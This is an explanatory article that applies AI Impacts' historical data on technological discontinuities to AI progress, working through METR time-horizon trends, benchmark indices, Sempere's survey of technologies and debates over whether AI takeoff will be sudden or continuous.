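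### Jumps by type of metric

AI Impacts' results by type of metric fit this explanation. In its terms, a feature measures a good quality that isn't the main purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship. A performance proxy, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, is closer to the purpose. A value proxy also takes account of costs. Separately, it distinguished products that people use from technical quantities, such as the energy of particles in an accelerator, and from measures of whole industries or society.

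| Type of metric | Trends | Trends with a substantial discontinuity | Trends with a large discontinuity | Substantial discontinuities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 11 | 73 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All other types | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

None of the six trends in product performance had a large discontinuity, compared with 11 of the 16 trends in product features. If every trend had the same 39% chance of a large discontinuity, a group of six would have none about one time in twenty. But the trends aren't independent, and Grace describes the categories as loose. Product features also include several overlapping metrics, such as four versions of the height record, which inflates their total of 73.

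AI Impacts did not say in its summary how it classified the two AI metrics. Chess ratings seem to fit under product performance, since chess programs are built to win games. ImageNet's error rate could fit there too, because it measures how well a program recognises images, but one could also call it a technical metric because the contest served research.

The classification affects how much we can infer about AI from the pattern. If the two AI metrics are among the six performance trends, only four come from other technologies, and those four must account for both of the category's discontinuities. We would then have very little separate evidence that performance metrics progress smoothly. We also couldn't use the pattern to predict smooth AI progress without partly counting the AI results twice.

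Performance could still plausibly be smoother, because the chess list and the ImageNet contest attracted people who were trying to improve those exact scores, much as shipping lines tried to win the Blue Riband. An ability that AI developers get as a by-product of other work might jump more easily, because nobody would have been looking for the small improvements along the way.

### When a jump starts faster progress

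Many of the jumps came at the start of a faster trend. Grace found at least one fairly sharp rate change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a rate change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The method itself produces some of this overlap, because the first record of a much faster period will often come earlier than it would have at the previous rate.

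According to AI Impacts, airspeed records rose by 16 miles per hour a year before the Fairey Delta 2 and by 129 a year from then until 1965. But the rate can change without a ten-year jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* reports an even sharper change around the time of the first jet cars, from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year. Those records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of a single linear trend through all the earlier ones.

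The highest temperature at which any material could superconduct, or conduct electricity without resistance, had risen slowly since 1911, and physicists thought it couldn't go much above 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). The faster trend began in 1986, when researchers found a ceramic that worked at 35 kelvin. This broke the supposed limit but was only 26 years early, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. The next year, the related material YBa2Cu3O7 reached 93 kelvin, which was the jump of 140 years.

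Other materials raised the superconducting temperature record to 105 kelvin later in 1987 and above 130 kelvin by 1993. AI Impacts estimates that the record rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. AlexNet may also have started a faster trend, on a smaller scale, but Deep Rybka 3 did not.

The faster progress in airspeed and superconductors eventually ended. AI Impacts' airspeed series stops in 1976, and Wikipedia's *List of flight airspeed records* still lists the Lockheed SR-71, an aircraft of that era, as the record-holder for crewed jet aircraft. The superconductor record at ordinary pressure stood at 133 kelvin for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*, though some materials superconduct at higher temperatures under extreme pressure. Researchers at the University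 of Houston have since raised the ordinary-pressure record to 151 kelvin, according to The Daily Perspective's *Houston researchers break 30-year superconductivity record, but the finish line remains distant* (2026). The gain of 18 kelvin over about 33 years averages roughly 0.55 kelvin a year, close to the rate before 1986.

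## Can a fast-moving AI trend clear a ten-year threshold?

In the fastest AI trends, a jump of ten years is practically impossible. The length of the software tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months. Ten years at that rate is 30 doublings, so a model would have to complete tasks about a billion times as long as the trend predicts to be ten years ahead.

AI Impacts divides each gain by the previous rate of progress, so the faster a metric has been improving, the fewer years the same gain equals. If a metric has been improving very slowly, even a trivial gain can equal more than a century of progress.

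### Two metres at Beauvais

Beauvais Cathedral in France reached 153 metres in 1569, which made it the tallest freestanding structure in the world. It was only 2 metres taller than the previous record-holder, yet AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts it 138 years ahead of the trend. The trend starts at 5 metres in 10,000 BC and ends at 151 metres in 1549:

previous rate = (151 − 5) ÷ 11,549 = 0.01264 metres a year

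years early = 2 ÷ 0.01264 − 20 = 138

Much larger gains later in the same series equalled fewer years of progress. The Empire State Building added 62 metres in 1931 and came 19 years early, because the record had been rising by about 3 metres a year since 1874. At that rate, the 2 metres at Beauvais would have equalled eight months of progress. The Burj Khalifa in Dubai added 277 metres in 2009 and came 35 years early.

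Before it lost its spire, Lincoln Cathedral had been taller than Beauvais Cathedral, but the series covers only structures still standing at the time. Grace did not judge the Beauvais jump robust. Measured by years alone, though, it is a large discontinuity and the Burj Khalifa is a moderate one.

### How big a jump equals ten years?

The AI trend that doubles every few months comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to have a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert takes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

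METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days for the whole series, which starts in 2019, and 130.8 days for models since 2023. METR has since updated its measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

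For any exponential trend, we can calculate how far above the trend a record must be to come ten years early:

factor above trend = 2^(10 ÷ doubling time in years)

The table applies this to several metrics. The AI benchmark figure uses an index that doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, which Douglas and Verstyuk built from thousands of machine-learning tests. The airspeed figure is based on an exponential trend, although AI Impacts treated airspeed growth as linear.

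| Metric | Doubling time | How far above trend a record must be to come ten years early |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive power per unit of weight, 800–1942 | 605 years | 1.2% |
| Warship tonnage, 1637–1855 | 163 years | 4% |
| Airspeed, 1903–1955 | 7.5 years | 2.5 times |
| Index of AI benchmarks | 2.5 to 3 years | 10 to 16 times |
| Time horizon, since 2019 | 6.5 months | 390,000 times |
| Time horizon, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 250 million times |
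| Time horizon, latest estimate | 3.6 months | 11 billion times |

Before 1945, an explosive only 1.2% more powerful than the trend predicted would have been a moderate discontinuity. AI progress is at the other extreme. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, a model ten years ahead of it would complete tasks that each take one person more than 200 million years of full-time work. Nobody could set such a task or time a human expert on it.

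In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. The updated tests include longer tasks, but no realistic set of tasks could show a jump equal to ten years of progress at the current rate.

Improvement on a metric can also speed up so much that a jump of the same size equals far fewer years of progress than before. Douglas and Verstyuk quote an estimate that the computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010, and every six months from 2010 to 2022. A system trained with 100 times as much computing power as the trend predicted would have been ten years early in the first period, but only a little over three years early in the second.

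### How early was Claude Opus 4.6?

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is an example of an impressive jump in a fast trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model's time horizon was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

At a doubling time of 4.3 months, Opus 4.6's doubling in two months came 2.3 months early. We can also calculate the previous rate from two end points, as AI Impacts does. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and 33 months later GPT-5.2 reached 6 hours. That is 6.5 doublings, or one every 5.1 months, so by this measure Opus 4.6 came about three months early.

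The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The table shows the result for both the central estimate and the top of the interval. If Opus 4.6's horizon was really 5 hours and GPT-5.2's was really 6, Opus 4.6 would not have set a record.

| Previous rate | Doubling time | Months early at 12 hours | Months early at 66 hours |
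|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trend since 2023 | 4.3 months | 2 | 13 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, end points only | 5.1 months | 3 | 16 |
| METR's trend since 2019 | 6.5 months | 4 | 20 |

Even the highest figure is under two years. A model eleven times as capable as the last record-holder by this measure would still fall far short of a moderate discontinuity.

The ten-year threshold would be much easier to reach on a linear trend. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the time horizon rose by an average of about 130 minutes a year. At that rate, Opus 4.6 was 2.6 years early, and a horizon of 28 hours would have put it ten years early. But METR found that an exponential trend fits its data much better, so a ten-year jump on the linear trend would mostly result from choosing the wrong kind of trend.

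When jumps are a few months long, release dates matter much more than they did for cathedrals. If Anthropic had held Opus 4.6 back for another two months, the model would have been one month early instead of three. Companies do hold back finished models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased in early November.

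Missing records can also create a false jump. METR warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and some important releases have no estimate. In this trend, one missing model could account for most of a three-month lead.

### Slower AI metrics

Some abilities of the same models have improved more slowly, which makes a jump of several years possible. One example is the length of task a model can do without first writing out its reasoning, which *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts at probably 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to forecast about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. On their central estimates, Astra was three or four years ahead of that forecast.

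That is the longest lead in this group of AI measurements, but it is measured against a forecast, not by AI Impacts' method. It is also uncertain, because Astra solved nearly all the test tasks. The researchers' wider range runs from 8 minutes to an hour, and at 8 minutes the model would be only a little over a year early. The UK's AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes, using only mathematics problems.

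The forecast implied a doubling every 11 to 17 months. At that rate, a model would have to be between 130 and 1,500 times ahead of the trend to be ten years early. That would still be an extraordinary jump, but not an absurd one like a factor of 11 billion.

The trend may also be slower in ordinary work than in METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI to measure how long a real research task can be for a model to complete it 80% of the time. He finds that this length grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. METR notes that its tasks are tidier than most paid work and that AI systems do worse on messier ones.

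Whether AI is ahead of schedule depends heavily on the metric. Naam finds OpenAI's real-world results well behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi looks instead at how much AI speeds up AI research, and thinks progress is several months ahead of the same scenario.

### Two years of progress in one

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it can still track progress after models master any single test. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index in an 11-week investigation of the company's research. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR's report as quoted by The Indian Express.

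METR describes this as roughly two years of earlier progress in one year. If we treat the whole year as a single jump, AI Impacts' formula subtracts the year that passed:

years early = 1.9 − 1 = 0.9

The confidence interval is 0.5 to 1.8 years. To be ten years early after one year, Anthropic's models would have had to improve 11 times as fast as before. This calculation depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so the size of an index point doesn't matter.

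But a year of faster progress can be made up of several small jumps. Suppose a new record comes every three months and contains 1.9 times the usual progress. Each record is then only about 2.7 months early. After two surprising records, AI Impacts would start a new trend at the higher rate, and later records would be on schedule. A lasting near-doubling of the rate of progress would therefore never appear as a discontinuity, although after 11 years the index would be ten years ahead of the old trend.

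The change could be a jump or a change in the rate of progress. Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, with progress at the same rate before and after it.

Anthropic's unreleased models suggest a lasting change in the rate of progress instead. Zvi reports that the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 times, in one of Anthropic's model reports, to about 1.9 times when METR included the newer internal models. He thinks these models rule out a one-time jump. But the additional results cover only a few months, and METR compared them with a period of only 19 months, from March 2024 to October 2025.

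### Why a new benchmark can't settle the question

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, have risen very steeply, but the benchmark is too new to have a meaningful previous rate. Some made-up scores show how badly the calculation can go wrong.

Suppose the best score on a new benchmark is 0.2% at launch and 0.5% a month later, and a new model reaches 20% three months after that. That model is 5.2 years ahead of a linear trend through the first two scores. If the first score had been 0.4%, it would be 16 years ahead. On an exponential trend, it would be one month ahead in the first case and just over 13 months in the second.

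So whether the third model is a moderate discontinuity depends on a difference of 0.2 percentage points in the first score, perhaps one lucky answer. The choice of trend matters even more and, as with AlexNet, we can't tell from two early scores which trend is right.

The first few scores on such a benchmark can produce almost any count, but a ten-year jump is impossible later on that scale. After the score of 20%, the linear trend from launch is rising by almost 5 points a month. Only 80 points remain, so even a perfect score the next day would be just 16 months early.

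When a contest's rounds are far apart, it is easier to measure progress in rounds first and then convert to years. CASP, the protein-structure contest in which DeepMind's AlphaFold competed, takes place every two years. An entry that makes two rounds' worth of progress in one round is one round ahead, or two years early. AlphaFold would have needed six rounds' worth of progress in a single round to be ten years early.

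### Other ways to measure a jump

AI Impacts also tabulated other measures of its discontinuities, including the number of years each one was ahead of the earlier trend divided by the length of that trend. The "Fat Man" bomb was 6,802 years ahead of a 1,142-year trend, a ratio of 5.96. The Fairey Delta 2 was 19 years ahead of a 52-year trend, a ratio of 0.37.

This ratio has a simple meaning that becomes clear if we rearrange the formula:

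years early ÷ length of trend = new gain ÷ total earlier gain − years since last record ÷ length of trend

The last term is usually small, so the ratio is roughly the jump divided by all the earlier progress in the trend. The first nuclear weapons increased explosive power per unit of weight by about six times as many doublings as chemists had achieved since the invention of gunpowder. The Fairey Delta 2 added a bit more than a third as much speed as aircraft had gained since 1903.

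The table shows this ratio alongside the number of years and another AI Impacts measure, the new record divided by the last one. The AI rows are new calculations from the figures above. AlexNet's row uses images per mistake, and the Opus 4.6 row uses its central estimate and the end-point trend from GPT-4.

| Record | Years early | Years early ÷ length of trend | Factor over last record |
|---|---|---|---|
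| "Fat Man" bomb | 6,802 | 5.96 | 2,432 |
| R-7 missile | about 500 | 64 | 35 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight | 351 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 superconductor | 140 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Beauvais Cathedral | 138 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Fairey Delta 2 | 19 | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| AlexNet | 6 | about 6 | 1.6 |
| Deep Rybka 3 | 4 | 0.2 | not meaningful |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 |

AlexNet's ratio matches that of nuclear weapons, mostly because the ImageNet trend before it lasted only one year, so dividing the jump by the trend's length changes nothing. If twelve years of contest results had shown the same yearly progress, AlexNet would still be almost six years early, but its ratio would fall to about 0.5.

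The R-7 missile's ratio is more than ten times that of nuclear weapons for a similar reason. AI Impacts compared the missile with a new trend it had started for aircraft, which covered only eight years.

The ratio does handle some cases better than years do. Beauvais Cathedral drops from 138 years to 0.01, which is a much fairer description of 2 extra metres. The Eiffel Tower's two trends also change places. Its 9,449-year jump has a ratio of only 0.8, while the 54-year jump, the one Grace judged robust, has a ratio of 5.4. (But the trend behind the 54-year jump was only ten years long, so part of that high ratio comes from scant data too.)

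A fast trend can also produce a high ratio. To match the Fairey Delta 2's ratio of 0.37, Opus 4.6 would have needed to be about a year ahead of the trend, with a time horizon of roughly 42 hours, which is inside METR's confidence interval. So we can't rule out that Opus 4.6 was as large a jump as the aircraft by this ratio, even though it can't come close when jumps are measured in years.

Dividing a new record by the previous one doesn't require a trend, so it is useful for new benchmarks, but it ignores how long the improvement took. Opus 4.6 doubled the record in two months, while the 1919 flight quadrupled one that had stood for almost ten years. A fairer measure divides the new record by the value the trend predicted for that date. Opus 4.6 was about 1.5 times the predicted value, and "Fat Man" was about 2,400 times.

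The factor of improvement also depends on how we express the metric. AlexNet improved the number of images per mistake by a factor of 1.6, but raised the share of images labelled correctly only from 74.2% to 83.6%, a factor of 1.13. Factors make no sense for Elo ratings, because their zero point is arbitrary. Deep Rybka 3's lead of 303 points is easier to understand as an expected score of about 85% against the previous leader.

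Years are still the right unit for measuring how much preparation time people lost, because a year of warning is the same length in any field. They are a poor measure of how much better the new technology is. A record ten times above trend would be about 2,000 years early in explosives, 25 years early in airspeed if its trend is exponential, and one year early in METR's time horizons at the latest rate. The factor above trend is a better measure of the size of the improvement if the metric has a meaningful zero. The ratio of the jump to the length of the trend is best for judging whether the jump was large by a field's own standards, but only when the field has a long and reasonably complete series of records.

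## What do the results say about the chance of a sudden jump in AI?

AI Impacts concluded that a large jump in AI is unlikely unless AI differs from other technologies in some relevant way, and it wasn't convinced that AI does. Its figures imply about a 1% chance that a given AI metric will have a large robust discontinuity in the next ten years. They also imply about a 14% chance that AI will pass a particular level, such as human ability, in a jump of that kind. Both numbers are more likely to be too high than too low, because they come from trends that AI Impacts chose for looking likely to jump.

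### From past jumps to a chance for AI

AI Impacts starts from the base rate, which is how often large discontinuities happen in technology generally. In 2018, it called this rate "extremely low", but it had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years by then, compared with 88 in the finished collection.

Grace wrote in 2020 that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. She had inferred that few existed because good examples were hard to find. Later, people suggested better examples, and the researchers found many jumps where they weren't looking for them.

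AI Impacts expresses the frequency of large robust discontinuities in several ways:

| Measure | All trends | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Number per trend per year | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Share of total progress | 14% | 38% |
| Share of trends that ever had one | 32% | – |

The simplest estimate for AI uses the yearly rate. Suppose an AI metric is as likely to jump as the average trend in the collection, the risk is the same every year, and each year is independent of the others. Then:

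chance of a jump within *n* years = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*

This gives a 1.0% chance that a single metric will jump within ten years, and 2.0% within twenty. With 20 independent AI metrics, the chance that at least one would jump within ten years is 18%, although most of those jumps would matter only to people working on that problem.

Counting by records gives a much higher chance. If a metric gets one new record a year and each has a 1.4% chance of being a large robust discontinuity, the chance of at least one is 13% over ten years and 25% over twenty. The methods disagree because records in the older trends often came decades or centuries apart, so the yearly rate includes long periods without a new record. But the rate per record can't be right for AI either. At four records a year, it would give a 43% chance within ten years, even though more frequent records usually each contain less progress.

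The share of progress avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how much time passes or how many records there are. In the average trend, 14% of progress came from large robust discontinuities. So if we pick a level on the metric at random, there is a 14% chance that progress passed it in such a jump. The chance is the same for human-level AI if that level is no easier or harder to jump over than any other.

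We can't apply the hundred-year threshold to AI so easily. METR's time horizons grow so fast that even a ten-year jump is practically impossible. For such fast metrics, the 14% is better read as a rough chance that AI passes the level in a jump covering a large share of the metric's total progress, however few years that equals.

### How reliable are these frequencies?

The choice of trends probably makes these frequencies too high, but missing data could make them too low. The researchers studied some trends for only part of their history. For seven trends, they usually had too little data to do much more than check whether one data point was plausibly a jump, and they found no discontinuities in any of them.

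The yearly rate also depends on how we average. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and then averaged those rates, so a trend that covers a few decades counts as much as one that covers twelve thousand years. When it pooled the years of all trends instead, the rate fell to about 0.0002 a year. If that figure refers to the 14 large robust discontinuities, the collection covers about 70,000 years of trends. Three series of structure heights, each starting in 10,000 BC, would account for about half of those years.

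We can check how much ancient history matters by leaving it out. Of the ten events that produced large robust discontinuities, only the Pyramid of Djoser came before 1800. The other nine produced 11 discontinuities. If all 38 trends had run without a break from 1800 to 2015, they would cover 8,170 years, which gives a rate of 0.0013 discontinuities a year. The true rate must be higher because many trends cover a much shorter period. If they cover 100 years each on average, the rate is 0.0029. The chance of a jump within ten years is between 1.3% and 2.9%, which is still small.

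The finding that 32% of trends had a large robust discontinuity is compatible with a rate of 0.001 a year, though it sounds far less reassuring. A trend with that yearly rate would have a 32% chance of at least one jump over about 390 years. The yearly rate is more relevant to someone planning for the next decade, and the 32% to someone who wants to know whether a technology will ever jump.

The two AI trends cover too few years to show whether AI follows the general pattern. Together, the chess ratings and the ImageNet results before AlexNet's win cover about 36 years. At a rate of 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, we would expect 0.04 in that time. If AI were ten times as prone to jumps as other technologies, we would expect 0.36, and there would still be a 70% chance of finding none.

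### Sempere's survey of 50 technologies

A fairer sample would include technologies that nobody chose for their jumps. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere warned that he had heard about the Great Eastern because it was surprising. He suggested working through Wikipedia's lists of branches of engineering and science instead.

Sempere later did something similar in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He read about 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether each one's progress had been discontinuous. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the sample.

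This method can include changes that are hard to measure, but it relies heavily on one person's judgement. Sempere suspected that his interest in jumps might make him see too many. His standard was also looser than AI Impacts'. For example, he counted radar as a discontinuity because it progressed so fast during the Second World War, even though it improved in small steps over several versions. He noted that German submarines became much less effective as a result.

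To compare his results with AI Impacts', Sempere assumed that a third of his 12 big discontinuities would turn out to be large and robust if someone studied them thoroughly. That makes 4 technologies out of 50, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. He thought the robustness test was too strict, because it excluded the fall in book prices after the invention of the printing press.

A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts project checked the overlap between the two studies. AI Impacts had investigated eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere had rated seven of those eight as plausibly big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had found large robust discontinuities in three of the seven. If the same fraction held for all 12 technologies that Sempere rated this way, about five would have large robust discontinuities, or 10% of the sample. This fits Sempere's estimate, but an overlap of eight technologies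 is very small.

Sempere also estimated how long a technology takes to have its first big discontinuity, if it has one at all. The average was 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year, but people had worked on printing and some of the other technologies for many centuries. When he left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if later, the average fell to 88 years, or about 1% a year. Combining a 10% chance that a technology ever jumps with a 1% yearly chance for those that do, the overall chance is again about 0.1% a year.

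For AI, Sempere raised these figures to a 30% chance that it ever has a large robust discontinuity and, if it does, a 2% chance per year. He said he was relying on his forecasting experience and hadn't adjusted the figures in a principled way. The table converts his figures into chances over ten and twenty years and compares them with estimates from AI Impacts' data.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
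|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, all years pooled | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| AI Impacts, average of the trends' rates | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| AI Impacts, since 1800 | 1.3–2.9% | 2.7–5.6% |
| AI Impacts, by record, with one record a year | 13% | 25% |
| Sempere, any technology | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Sempere, AI | 5.5% | 10% |

Sempere's AI estimate was higher partly because he thought GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a discontinuity. Commenters disagreed, and one pointed out that OpenAI had found a regular relationship between a model's size and its performance, which GPT-3 continued. Sempere then looked at charts in the GPT-3 paper, which suggested to him that the model's ability to predict text had not jumped.

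GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about ten times as many as the largest model four months earlier. But model sizes were already growing fast, from 340 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in February 2020, according to figures Sempere gives. On an exponential trend through those two points, GPT-3 arrived less than a year early.

Sempere's sample can also help correct AI Impacts' 14% for the way it chose trends. If 10% of ordinary technologies have a large robust discontinuity, rather than 32%, and these jumps contribute as much progress when they happen, the share of progress that comes from jumps falls to about 4%. This estimate is very rough, because Sempere judged whole technologies while AI Impacts measured individual metrics.

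### Is AI a special case?

A base rate is only a starting point, and the main disagreement is about whether AI is unusual. Like AI Impacts, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects mostly continuous progress. He thinks very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, and will already have changed the world a great deal by the time anyone builds the latter. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence may be an exception, with a threshold beyond which a system suddenly becomes much more capable.

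Yudkowsky's evidence includes human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, but only humans build cities and spacecraft. If a fairly small change in the brain made that much difference, a small change to an AI system might too.

Christiano and AI Impacts reply that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science or build technology. Chimpanzees need other skills to survive, and humans are not so far ahead of them in those. AI Impacts infers that if something had selected directly for human-like success, it would probably have produced minds like ours but somewhat worse. It also isn't clear how much of human success comes from individual intelligence rather than from language and other ways of sharing ideas.

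This reply weakens the evidence for a threshold but doesn't rule one out. Even if a gradual route to general intelligence exists, AI developers may take a different one. AI Impacts would find the evolutionary argument more convincing if individual humans turned out to be far better than apes at mental abilities that evolution had plausibly been selecting for.

Another argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence may depend on one or a few simple ideas that nobody has found yet. Yudkowsky similarly thinks a system can have 19 of 20 crucial insights and still lack most of the ability. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things before, yet large jumps are rare. But it hadn't tested whether simple inventions lead to jumps more often than complicated ones. It would take the argument more seriously if they did and there were strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually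 simple.

Another possible reason to expect a jump is that developers can copy AI, but AI Impacts doesn't see how copying could cause one. Building the first system with human-level general intelligence might be hard, while running thousands of copies would be easy, but AI Impacts points out that this is true of all software. A new audio player doesn't transform the world overnight, because each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying could, however, make an existing jump much more important.

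A sudden increase in spending could cause a jump, as it may have done for AlphaGo. One commenter on Sempere's survey thought that a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra mostly assumed no such increase, and didn't remember it covering whether any major player might be secretly running a project like the Manhattan Project. Another commenter replied that a large jump in spending seemed infeasible. If the United States had been running such a project for five years, it would have cost about $1 trillion, compared with about $100 million for the AI projects of the time. Even that 10,000-fold difference equalled slightly less than four years of progress at the rate the computing power behind leading AI systems was then growing.

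### Can a smooth metric hide a sudden change?

Yudkowsky also argues that a metric can rise smoothly while the things people care about change abruptly. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* goes further, arguing that a researcher with enough hindsight and enough variables to choose from can make almost any development look continuous. The commenter thinks we should instead ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. For example, European ships may have improved gradually, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs.

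Sempere replied that he hadn't searched for ways to make progress look smooth. If he had done so by accident, his 24% would be too low. This is a fair defence of his survey, but it doesn't show that a smooth AI benchmark would give governments or the public much warning.

AI Impacts argues that the things people care about should progress more smoothly than technical metrics. In its hypothetical example, guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would fire much faster bullets than earlier guns, but it would also be much more expensive, so value for money would hardly jump.

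Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since early ones were far more powerful for their weight but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. But AI Impacts describes the argument as theoretical and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it in general. The argument also holds only if manufacturers know about the threshold in advance. If AI developers don't know which improvement will make a system much more useful, they can't spend extra money to reach it, and the system's value could still jump.

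AI Impacts' frequencies also leave out the moment when a metric first rises above zero. The first roller coaster was an infinite improvement in the number of roller coasters, but it wasn't an important discontinuity. Some people think AI could matter because of a rise from zero, by having a powerful ability that no earlier technology had. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability should also cause a jump in some broader metric that people had already been improving, such as how well a company turns resources into profit.

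### Fast progress without a jump

AI progress could also become extremely fast without a single large jump. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, each improvement could make the next one come a little sooner. AI Impacts says this wouldn't strictly be a discontinuity, although it could look much like one to people living through it. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect very fast progress once AI reaches human level. They disagree mainly about how much AI will improve and change the world before then.

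AI Impacts was sceptical of this feedback loop because similar loops are common and very few become powerful enough to dominate everything else. It said it would reconsider if quantitative models predicted very fast growth. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents such a model. It estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of the world's intellectual work, measured by economic value, to being able to automate all of it.

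In the model, AI improves as developers spend more money, buy better chips and find better algorithms. As AI automates more of the research, chips and algorithms improve faster. In Davidson's central scenario, the transition takes 5 years, compared with 14 if AI doesn't speed up its own development. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs gives a median of 2.9 years.

The model assumes that AI improves continuously as research continues, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a jump is. Davidson therefore adjusted the results by eye, rather than using AI Impacts' frequencies, to allow for sudden advances and for delays in training and using new systems.

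| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| Davidson's own estimate | 0.3 years | 3 years | 20 years |

The adjustment barely changes the median but makes both very fast and very slow transitions more likely. The model does include one abrupt change, in investment rather than in the technology itself. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a "wakeup" point at which investors realise how important AI is and start spending much more on it.

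Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* uses AI Impacts' historical research to study how suddenly economic growth has sped up. It quotes Christiano's definition of a slow transition, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Even this slow transition would involve far faster growth than any in modern history, since the most recent doubling in the report's data took about 19 years.

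The report compares the length of each doubling with the one before it. Between 1100 and 1913, each of the four doublings was two to three times as fast as the previous one. AI Impacts found that growth may have sped up by a factor of more than four around the invention of agriculture. Davidson's best guess is that AI will cause a couple of speed-ups by a factor of three or four, and he puts the chance of one exceeding a factor of eight at more than 20%.

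How people can prepare depends on whether progress jumps or just becomes very fast. With continuous progress, developers will have systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and can use them to test safety methods or help supervise their successors. After a large jump, the last system they studied might be too different from the new one to help much. But according to the report, a faster transition also leaves less time for this work, even without a jump.
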